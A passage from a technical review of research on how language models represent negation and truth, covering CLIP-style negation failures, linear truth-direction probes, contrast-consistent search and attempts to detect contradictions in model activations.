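where *α* is how strongly the second image's vector shows the dog, and *β* is how strongly the query's vector points towards dogs. Since *α* is positive, the query prefers the right image only if *β* is negative. But training pulls the query towards images that match it, and those contain no dog, so this pull gives *β* no reason to go below zero. The model can learn to ignore the dog but not to count it against an image. The argument leaves out the part of training that pushes mismatched pairs apart, which Kim and colleagues treat only approximately. It also assumes that the cat contributes equally to both images. Real models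 scale every image vector to the same length, so adding a dog would probably reduce the cat's share and give the right image a small advantage.

Both recent papers address this by separating content from polarity outside the model. A small program splits the caption into what it affirms and what it denies, the model scores the image for each part as if both were affirmative, and a formula counts a match with the denied part against the image. With no change to the encoders, this raised So400m's accuracy from 23.9 to 81.0 percent in Kim and colleagues' version. In Pokhrel and colleagues' version, CLIP rose from 39.3 to 78.7 percent and another SigLIP 2 model from 25.1 to 84.8 percent. Part of the gain in the second version comes from comparing the four captions with one another. Without that comparison, CLIP reached 70.3 percent. With six or eight captions, accuracy dropped by about 9 to 16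 points. The method also works only for denying that an object is present, not for denying a relation between objects, because detecting a fruit and a bowl does not show whether the fruit is in the bowl.

The failure occurs in models that reduce the whole comparison to one similarity score. Kim and colleagues' argument does not directly apply to assistants that accept images, because these generate their answers word by word. Sammani and colleagues relied on such a model to judge whether an object was absent from a picture. CLIP's encoders contain much of the necessary information about objects, their attributes and the presence of a negation, but CLIP lacks a step like the product of polarities in Doan and colleagues' scheme. With such a step, a "no" in the caption would turn evidence for a dog into evidence against the match.

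## Whether the internal marking of truth follows negation

A language model that combines content with polarity should mark "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" with opposite truth values. Levinstein and Herrmann looked for this reversal in LLaMA 30b using small neural networks as probes, a method that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed. Levinstein and Herrmann trained each probe on activations for true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics, then tested it on scientific facts, a topic left out of the training data. They also tested it on negated versions of some of these facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

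| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts, after affirmative training | Negated facts, after training that included other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be about 50 percent accurate. A probe unaffected by "not" would label each negated statement the same as the original. It would therefore mislabel the negation whenever it labeled the original correctly, and its accuracy would be about 18 percent. The probes' actual accuracy was between these two figures, at 37 to 41 percent, so they seem to have responded largely to the content of the statements and only weakly, if at all, to the negation.

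For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the tested facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. This raised the probes' scores only slightly above chance. When they swapped the roles of facts and companies, the probes scored 43 to 56 percent on negated statements before the extra training and 57 to 63 percent after.

They conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements. But the low scores could also arise if the training data contained too few negations, or if LLaMA 30b had no internal marking of truth that reverses when a statement is negated.

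### Training on both polarities

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, obtained much better results with simpler statements and simpler probes. They tested three LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, on statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'". Their preferred probe subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the difference as the truth direction, so it requires no optimisation.

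Negated statements are useful because they separate truth from probability. In the 70-billion-weight model, the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the model gave it was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89. A probe that had learned to detect probable text would therefore seem to detect truth very well until someone tested it on negations. Marks and Tegmark trained such a probe on text with likely and unlikely endings, and it did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability conflict.

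Probes generalised better to other datasets when they were trained on statements about cities and their negations. Most of the improvement was on negated statements about Spanish words, so what the probes had learned about "not" carried over to a new topic.

The number comparisons "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "Seventy-four is larger than sixty-one" contain the same words, so a bag-of-words classifier cannot separate the true one from the false one. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth value, as adding "not" does, but without a negative word. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller" in the 13-billion-weight model, but in the same direction in the 70-billion-weight model. In both models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison correctly classified more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish vocabulary, which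 have little in common with number comparisons except that they can be true or false.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the models use these directions. They gave a model two statements about Spanish words, each labelled true or false, and a third for it to label. They added the truth direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if it was false, or subtracted it if it was true. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it labelled true ones "true", or labelled true statements "false" as confidently as false ones.

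| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction found from statements about cities and their negations had large effects in both models, on a topic that was not used to find it. Adding "smaller" weakened the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

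The last row calls for caution, because a direction derived from text that had nothing to do with facts still changed many of the model's verdicts, perhaps because truth and probability almost coincide for affirmative statements about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are good evidence that the direction affects the model's verdicts. But they altered activations only for affirmative statements, so their results don't show that the model uses the same direction when a statement contains "not".

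### One equation, two directions

Training on both polarities helps, but Marks and Tegmark's results did not fully explain why probes trained only on affirmative statements fail. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation. They recorded activations at the final full stop for statements on six topics and their negations, mainly in layer 12 of a post-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They approximated each activation *a* as

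*a* = *μ* + *τ* *t*_G + *τ* *p* *t*_P

Here *μ* is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. *τ* is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and *p* is +1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The vector *t*_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. The vector *t*_P reverses with polarity: among affirmative statements it points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

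The direction *t*_P, which Bürger and colleagues call the "polarity-sensitive truth direction", marks the truth value a statement would have without "not", rather than polarity, whose effect is already in *μ*. A statement's truth value *τ* is its polarity *p* times the truth value it would have without "not", so multiplying *τ* by *p* recovers the latter. For "Paris is not in France", both *τ* and *p* are −1, and their product is +1, the truth value of "Paris is in France". On this account, the activation contains two truth values, one for the whole statement and one for the statement without "not".

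Now consider a probe trained only on affirmative statements. In its training data *p* is always +1, so the activations are *μ* + *τ*(*t*_G + *t*_P). True and false statements separate along *t*_G + *t*_P, and nothing in the data reveals that this is a sum of two directions. For a negated statement, *p* is −1. After subtracting *μ*, the probe's score is

(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*τ* *t*_G − *τ* *t*_P) = *τ*(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²)

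The vertical bars stand for a vector's length. The cross terms cancel, so the result does not depend on the angle between the two directions. If *t*_P is longer than *t*_G, the bracket is negative and the probe gives true negated statements negative scores.

If *t*_G has length 1, *t*_P has length 1.5, and they are at right angles, then affirmative statements score *τ*(1 + 2.25) = 3.25*τ* and negated ones score *τ*(1 − 2.25) = −1.25*τ*.

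| Statement | *τ* | *p* | *τ* × *p* | Score along *t*_G + *t*_P | Score along *t*_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3.25 | +1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | −1 | −3.25 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1.25 | +1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1.25 | −1 |

The reversed scores are smaller than the affirmative ones, so random variation between statements obscures them more easily. If this variation is normally distributed and large enough to reduce the probe's accuracy on affirmative statements to 82 percent, its accuracy on negated statements is about 36 percent, close to Levinstein and Herrmann's result. The lengths are invented and their probes were not linear, so the match is weak evidence, but the example shows how a probe can score well below 50 percent on negations and still do much better than one that ignores "not".

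Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because subtracting the average false activation from the average true one then cancels the contributions of *t*_P and leaves only *t*_G.

The equation can always be made to fit a single topic. Suppose that true and false affirmative statements separate along some vector *t*_A, and negated ones along any other vector *t*_N. Setting *t*_G = (*t*_A + *t*_N)/2 and *t*_P = (*t*_A − *t*_N)/2 makes the equation fit the averages exactly, even if *t*_A and *t*_N are unrelated. The result is informative because one pair of directions fits many topics. When Bürger and colleagues learned *t*_G from five topics, it separated true from false statements of both polarities on the sixth. A classifier built on *t*_G was about 94 percent accurate on new topics, as was an ordinary linear probe trained on both polarities.

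The activations also contain information about truth outside these two directions. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, presumably using cues that work only for that topic. They tested only simple negation. In the equation, *p* has two values, and a sentence like "It is not the case that Paris is not in Spain" should count as +1 although it contains two negations. Testing such sentences would show whether *t*_G follows the logic of negation or only the presence of a negative word.

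### From association to truth

The relative lengths of *t*_G and *t*_P change as a model processes a statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe for each of the 32 layers of a post-trained Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. They measured each probe's success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and an AUC near 0 means the probe almost always scores false statements higher than true ones.

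From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10. It rose in the middle layers, where probes trained only on affirmative statements worked on both affirmative and negated ones.

The relative strength of the two directions changes accordingly. In layer 7, *t*_P accounted for about 38 percent of the truth-related variation between activations, and *t*_G for about 10 percent. In layer 12, each accounted for about 33 percent. By the middle layers, *t*_G dominated and *t*_P was weakening. Bürger and colleagues had chosen layer 12 because true and false statements were furthest apart there, but it was also where the two directions were about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage of the computation,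 not how models represent truth in general.

They say the early probes mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. That can't be quite right, because a feature that marked only this would be the same for every affirmative statement, yet these probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. The early direction is better described as tracking whether the city and the country belong together. If so, the model first represents that Paris goes with France and only later combines this with the "not".

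Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar change in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions were at right angles, and finally they were the same. They suggested that the early feature might be "close association", as between Beijing and China. Association, which a bag-of-words model could detect, coincides with truth in the city statements without "not", because the false ones all name the wrong country.

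Comparisons of numbers support this interpretation. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false statements like "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along *t*_G but not along *t*_P. If *t*_P tracked the truth of un-negated content in general, it should separate them too. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model treats such comparisons as neither affirmative nor negated. A simpler explanation is that *t*_P tracks association, and fifty-one isn't associated with sixty-two the way Paris is with France. Statements such as "France is in Paris" would help decide between the explanations, since they are false but their terms are strongly associated.

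The evidence that the model represents a proposition comes from *t*_G, which requires the model to take account of the "not" and, in statements about numbers, of word order. *t*_P provides no such evidence if it is mostly association.

Small models can still be at the earlier stage halfway through their layers. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, examined layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. An affirmative truth direction had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction *t*_G reached 0.954 on the negated ones, so information about the truth of the whole statement was already present, although a probe trained on affirmative statements would miss it.

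Vicidomini also measured the cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions, which was −0.415. If *t*_G and *t*_P are at right angles, this similarity equals

(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²) / (|*t*_G|² + |*t*_P|²)

and a value of −0.415 makes *t*_P about 1.56 times as long as *t*_G. The invented lengths of 1 and 1.5 are therefore close to realistic for this model. When Vicidomini pooled pairs of true and false statements of both polarities, without labelling the polarity, the direction along which the pairs differed most was nearly identical to *t*_P, with a cosine similarity of 0.959. One would expect this if *t*_P is the longer of the two.

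At the other end of the range, *Social Priors* (2026) fitted the direction *t*_G in Qwen3-32B on statements about cities and Spanish words, and on their negations. The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 1.0, both among affirmative statements and among negated ones.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Researchers disagree about why probes have failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the failures to the probes, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute them to the models, because the same types of probe succeed with more capable ones. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the corresponding negations, one topic at a time. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B,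 on five in Llama-3.1-70B and on all six in its post-trained version. In the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference.

Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard. On Bürger and colleagues' equation, a linear probe passes if *t*_G is even slightly longer than *t*_P in the chosen layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, they chose layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues later found the two directions about equally strong. One would expect mixed results across topics at that layer, and a later layer might well have given better ones. The trend with capability may therefore partly reflect how early in its layers each model combines content with "not", not only whether it does so.

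Bao and colleagues also replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. Probes for truth then had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The probes therefore didn't create the truth direction, as classifiers that can choose among thousands of dimensions might.

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained a new probe on each set of altered statements instead of testing an old probe on them. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on negated statements separated true from false about as well as one trained on the originals. They infer that the model's representations are robust to negation and, like Levinstein and Herrmann, attribute the earlier failures to the trained probe.

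A new probe's success on negated statements doesn't show that a model's internal marking of truth follows negation. If every statement in a set is negated, each is true exactly when the original statement is false. A model whose activations were unaffected by "not" would have the same activations for both sets, so a new probe could succeed by learning the opposite labels. Detecting whether the marking follows negation requires a single probe that works on both affirmative and negated statements.

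Both sides are partly right. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't learn how to weigh *t*_G against *t*_P, so the failure depends on how researchers train the probe. How badly it fails depends on the lengths of the two directions, which are properties of the model and the layer.

Haller and colleagues' other results are harder to reconcile with the idea that models represent propositions. They trained new probes after adding typing errors, rearranging sentences in the style of "Much to learn, you still have", and translating them into French and Spanish. The probes became less accurate as the text became less like ordinary writing, and translation lowered their accuracy even though the translated text was no less probable under the model. A proposition should be the same whatever language expresses it. Some of the drop could come from translation errors, but the marking of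 truth seems to depend on wording more than it should if models represent propositions.

The internal marking of truth also depends on whether the prompt includes a question about truth. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, the two truth directions were almost at right angles, while different wordings of the question gave similar directions. A model could mark truth differently when it is asked to judge a statement, so a probe that follows negation in bare statements may not do so when the question is added.

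### Statements with parts

Negation that works only on simple sentences would be of limited use. In a conjunction such as "Paris is in France and Rome is in Spain", a model has to track the truth value of each part separately and combine them into a truth value for the whole. Li, Patil and Rawlins (2026), in *Propositional compositionality in neural language models*, report that they could decode the truth value of each part independently of that of the whole, and that they could affect the truth value of the whole by intervening on one part. They take this as evidence that language models use representations of propositions to build larger ones.

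Conjunctions whose other half is false are an especially useful check on such interventions. Making "Paris is in France" count as false should change the model's answer about the conjunction only if the other half is true. An intervention that simply pushed the model towards answering "false" would have the same effect whether the other half was true or false.

Other studies tested whether truth directions learned from simple statements also work for conjunctions, which join two statements with "and", and disjunctions, which join them with "or". Bürger and colleagues' classifier was right for 75 percent of these, compared with 94 percent of simple statements from new topics. When they included both types in their analysis, the two main directions still accounted for most of the truth-related variation. Bao and colleagues' probes also did better than chance on both types in Llama-3.1-8B, and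 for three of the six topics they did notably better on conjunctions than on disjunctions.

"And" is easier to represent than "not". If each part has the value 1 when true and 0 when false, the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both parts are true, so a weighted sum with a threshold can judge a conjunction. "Or" needs only a lower threshold. For negation, no such sum of polarity and content gives the truth value of the whole. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) illustrates the difference in two small Pythia models. Probes that received only a score for each separate feature could detect "A and B" by adding the scores, but had to multiply them to detect "exactly one of A and B". A model could therefore judge many conjunctions correctly without any operation as demanding as negation. Langedijk and colleagues' small transformer similarly handled "and" in new combinations but often failed with "not".

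A conjunction with one negated part would test both abilities at once. In "Paris is in France and Rome is not in Spain", both parts are true, but the association between Rome and Spain is weak. If researchers decode the second part as true, the model has already applied the "not" within that part. If they decode it as false, the decoded value probably reflects only association.

Truth directions become much less reliable when a judgement requires several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes trained on simple facts did much worse on these statements. A probe trained on the counting statements themselves reached an AUC of 0.82, so the model's representations did contain some information about their truth, but along a different direction from the one that worked for simple facts.

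### Truth as an accidental combination

The model might not use a truth direction in its reasoning, even if the direction follows negation perfectly. A statement with at most one "not" is false only if it contains a "not" or the claim without the "not" is false, but not both. Logicians call this combination *exclusive or*, or XOR.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) recounts a later observation by Samuel Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, that linear probes can often detect XORs of a model's features, even when the combination has no obvious use. Suppose that half of a set of statements begin with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:", and that half of each group contain "not". A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B can detect whether a statement has exactly one of the two features "Alice" and "not". Once the model's weights are shuffled, such a probe no longer beats the 75 percent accuracy that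 a cruder rule achieves, so the combination is a product of training.

If models encode such pointless combinations, they probably also encode the XOR of "negated" and "false content". A probe could then find a direction like *t*_G even in a model that never uses the truth of negated statements.

Marks also concluded that if a probe's training data hold one feature constant, the probe can't distinguish the other feature from the XOR of the two. This applies to a truth probe trained only on affirmative statements, since negation is constant in its data. *Compressed Computation* offers a partial explanation, based on a small artificial network, of why probes nevertheless often generalise. Reading a single feature from the network required weights no larger than 4, while reading the XOR required weights of up to about 13. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, which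 would favour the single feature. In the early layers of a language model, that feature would be association, so the probe would get negations wrong.

The objection shows that decoding alone isn't enough, but several findings make it unlikely that *t*_G is only a by-product. An accidental combination would probably stay weaker than the features it combines. In Llama 3.1, *t*_G starts out weaker than *t*_P but then overtakes it, and *t*_P fades, which looks more like a computation whose result replaces one of its inputs.

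Models may also learn truth values because these help them predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, which helped it predict what came next. They found a similar pattern in pretrained language models. In ordinary text, the truth of the whole statement would be a more useful signal than the truth of its un-negated content, because someone who writes "Paris is not in France" is likely to make other mistakes about geography.

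Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide the strongest reply. When they averaged over statements about cities and their negations, the contributions of *t*_P cancelled, so the direction they added was essentially *t*_G. Adding it changed the models' true-or-false outputs for statements about Spanish words by at least 81 percent of the difference between true and false statements. If the models didn't use this direction, adding it should have had no effect.

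But since those statements were all affirmative, the interventions can't show that the model relies on *t*_G to judge negated ones, and it may not always do so. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports two base models whose activations perfectly separated true from false negated statements, but whose answers did not reflect that separation.

The same intervention on negated statements would be a much better test. For example, *t*_P could be added to the activation of the true statement "Paris is not in Spain", so that Paris and Spain appear to be associated. If later layers still have to combine content with polarity, the model's verdict should change to "false", whereas the same addition to "Paris is in Spain" should change the verdict to "true". If the model has already combined them and relies on the result, adding *t*_P should make little difference, and subtracting *t*_G from the negated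 statement's activation should change the verdict to "false". Repeating the test in every layer would show where the model switches from using the association between Paris and Spain to using the truth value of the whole statement.

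## Whether internal contradictions can be found by inspection

If a model marks whole statements as true or false, an inspector could in principle read those marks for many statements and look for conflicts. The inspector would need a readable set of the propositions the model represents, a way to pair each one with its negation, and a measure of how badly the two conflict. Propositional probes produce a set of statements but can't express negation. A truth direction can score any statement, with or without "not", but the inspector has to think of which statements to test.

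A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Coherent credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to one, so conflict between them is easy to measure. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in *p* and 0.5 in not-*p*. The sum is 1.3, which is 0.3 too high. Someone who treated these credences as fair prices would pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if *p* is true, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if *p* is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer loses 30 cents either way. A sum below one is also incoherent, because someone who sold both tickets at those prices would be sure to lose money.

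### Conflicts that no pair reveals

Checking each statement against its own negation isn't enough. Consider four statements:

1. Paris is in France.
2. If Paris is in France, it is in Europe.
3. If Paris is in Europe, it is north of the equator.
4. Paris is not north of the equator.

Any three of these statements can be true together, but not all four. A model could have a credence of 0.9 in each statement and 0.1 in its negation, so each pair would add up to one. The conflict appears only when the credences in all four statements are added together. At least one statement must be false, so coherent credences can total at most 3, but these total 3.6.

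If *n* statements conflict only when taken together, coherent credences in them can total at most *n* − 1. For twenty statements the limit is 19, so credences of 0.9 in each, which total 18, are coherent. But if the inspector's instrument can only label each statement "true" or "false", it will label all twenty true. The inspector can therefore get an inconsistent list from a model whose credences are coherent.

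The number of combinations also grows quickly. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 10³⁰ subsets. A program can avoid checking each subset by searching for a way to make every statement true at once. But *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) points out that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Simple if-then chains like the one above are easy cases. The inspector also has to find the links between statements, which may be harder. If the model never represents statement 3 as a proposition and just tends to go from "Europe" to "north of the equator", the list will not contain the conflict.

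Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, put a conflict of this kind in the prompt. The model reads five rules that lead from X₀ to X₅, is told that X₀ holds and that X₂ is false, and has to say whether X₅ is true, false or indeterminate. They counted only "indeterminate" as correct. Most of the sixteen open models they tested followed consistent chains of up to 128 steps almost perfectly, but models without special training in reasoning scored essentially zero on the inconsistent premises. Reasoning models did better but were still unreliable.

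These scores are hard to interpret because a model could detect the conflict and still answer "true". The prompt didn't include an instruction to answer "indeterminate" if the premises conflicted, and "true" is defensible. In classical logic contradictory premises entail everything, and X₅ also follows if one ignores the claim about X₂.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known attempt to use consistency on a model's internals works in the opposite direction from an inspector. Instead of finding the model's marking of truth and checking whether it is consistent, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for something consistent and assume that it is truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), needs no statements labelled true or false:

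1. Turn each yes-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes *x*⁺, which ends in "Yes", and *x*⁻, which ends in "No".
2. Run the model on both texts and record an activation for each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the difference between the two words.
4. Fit a probe *p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) by minimising the loss below, averaged over all the pairs.
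5. Answer a question by averaging *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻), and checking whether the result is above 0.5.

The loss for one pair is

*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) + *p*(*x*⁻) − 1]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to one. The second rewards confidence, because otherwise a probe could get a perfect score by returning 0.5 for everything.

| *p*(*x*⁺) | *p*(*x*⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
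|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result. This means a probe's reported accuracy can't fall below 50 percent.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent. When prompts began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The activations evidently still contained information about the right answers.

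But CCS is badly suited to finding contradictions. It picks the direction in which the pairs look most consistent, so it tends to miss parts of the activations where they conflict. It also can't reveal credences like 0.8 in a statement and 0.5 in its negation. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, a probe that returned 0.6 and 0.4 could lower its loss by returning 0.99 and 0.01 instead, however unsure the model was. An inspector could still check how much a trained probe's outputs conflict on particular pairs. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) does something like this with a "Contradiction Index", applied to 622 pairs of harmful and safe statements. However, a high conflict score may only mean that the probe is poor.

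### Consistent features that are not truth

CCS assumes that few features other than truth would satisfy its loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy it perfectly. The proof takes two lines. Let *h* be 1 if a question has the feature, say an odd number of letters, and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with *p*(*x*⁺) = *h* and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1 − *h*:

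consistency term = [*h* + (1 − *h*) − 1]² = 0
confidence term = min{*h*, 1 − *h*}² = 0

This probe has the lowest possible loss, and it answers "Yes" to every question with an odd number of letters.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Subtracting both outputs from 1 reverses a probe's answer on any chosen example, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is still 0.1 away from 1. If the confidence term treats 0 and 1 alike, as in the corrected version that Farquhar and colleagues use, the loss doesn't change.

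The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training a simple probe on real activations would find one. To follow *h*, a probe has to detect when the question has the feature and the text ends in "Yes", or when neither is true. This is an exclusive or, of the kind that Marks found linear probes can often detect.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that the problem occurs in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and applied CCS to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The probes' accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. Many probes had instead learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended on the random values from which its training started. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes' predictions matched her opinion rather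 than the review's. The researchers acknowledge that these probes may have detected only whether the word Alice used matched the last word of the prompt. A method that ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the pairs differ most gave predictions similar to those of CCS, so the consistency term seems to contribute little.

One could add more laws of logic and probability to the loss. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a capable model can probably represent other people's beliefs, and those can be coherent too. No consistency test will distinguish a person's false but fully consistent beliefs from the model's own.

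Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with plain statements and their negations, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat".

| Layer (of 60) | Loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |

The probes' loss was very low, but their accuracy was close to chance. In layers 56 and 60 they had learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation, which satisfies the loss because each pair has exactly one negated member. Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, but these probes were small neural networks, and a network with a hidden layer can use other differences between the groups. A linear probe must give two groups with the same average activation the same average score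 before σ is applied, so it could hardly have produced averages like 0.99 and 0.01. The choice of probe may therefore explain how these probes detected "not", although Levinstein and Herrmann report accuracies of 50 to 57 percent across the set-ups they tried.

### What later work repaired

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found that linear CCS probes worked much better on simple statements than on harder datasets. In layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, the probes were about 99 percent accurate on statements about cities. On harder datasets, the results depended on the random starting values, and accuracy on one dataset of sentence pairs ranged from 49 to 90 percent.

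Their repair replaces the search with an exact calculation, which starts by adding the two activations in each pair. If one statement is true and the other false, whatever marks truth should cancel out, while anything the two statements share is doubled. A good direction is therefore one along which the sums vary much less than expected from the variation in the individual activations. Finding such directions is an eigenproblem, and the standard solution gives every direction a score for how strongly the pairs contrast along it and ranks the directions by that score. The method needs no random starting values, and its accuracy was about the same as that of CCS wherever CCS was reliable.

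The numbers also show when a dataset has failed to isolate one feature. In a dataset where the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event, two directions stood out. The first separated pleasant outcomes from unpleasant ones, and the second predicted the right choice 70 percent of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe. Schouten and Bloem also varied both the country and the "not" in statements about cities. The first direction they found separated true statements from false ones, the second tracked the truth of the statement without its "not", and the third tracked polarity. This is close to the structure Bürger and colleagues found with labelled statements, but a person still has to identify which of the three directions represents truth.

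Other repairs try to remove the distracting features. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and subtracts a separate average for each group, so a feature like "Banana" has less chance of dominating. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, gave up on activations and applied consistency to the labels that a model assigns. Their method searches for a set of labels that maximises

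*U* = *α* × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions)

where *α* sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be two different answers to one arithmetic problem, both labelled correct. Training Llama 3 models on the resulting labels worked as well as training them on the correct ones, both for arithmetic and for questions about common misconceptions. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such gains as regularisation: preferring labels that the pretrained model finds jointly likely protects against overfitting. On that account, coherence helps because the pretrained model is already a good guide to the data. When Wen and colleagues decided that good poems were those that mention the sun, which no model could have guessed, their method did no better than chance.

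The basic objection to CCS still applies. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) tested CCS and several newer methods on Llama 3.1 models. Most methods sorted public statements from a fact-checking website by political leaning, even when prompted for factual correctness. The methods also performed worse when nearly all the training examples were correct, or when some had no correct answer. No method was reliable on any of these problems, and combining methods only partly helped.

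### A contradiction in the prompt

A less ambitious approach tests whether a contradiction in the text a model reads can be detected from its activations. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on 85 short statements based on 17 philosophical cases. Each case had one standard version, three rewordings and a coherent control. For example, the control for a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle was "A square is drawn inside a circle." The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined.

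The model chose the expected label for only 55.3 percent of the 85 statements. It called 58 of them paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 controls. Linear probes did better at the simpler task of separating coherent statements from the rest. In layer 18, a probe had a *balanced accuracy* (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79. A classifier that used only the length of the input scored 0.54, and classifiers based on words and letter sequences scored at most 0.52. All versions of a case were kept together in either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a case from the training data.

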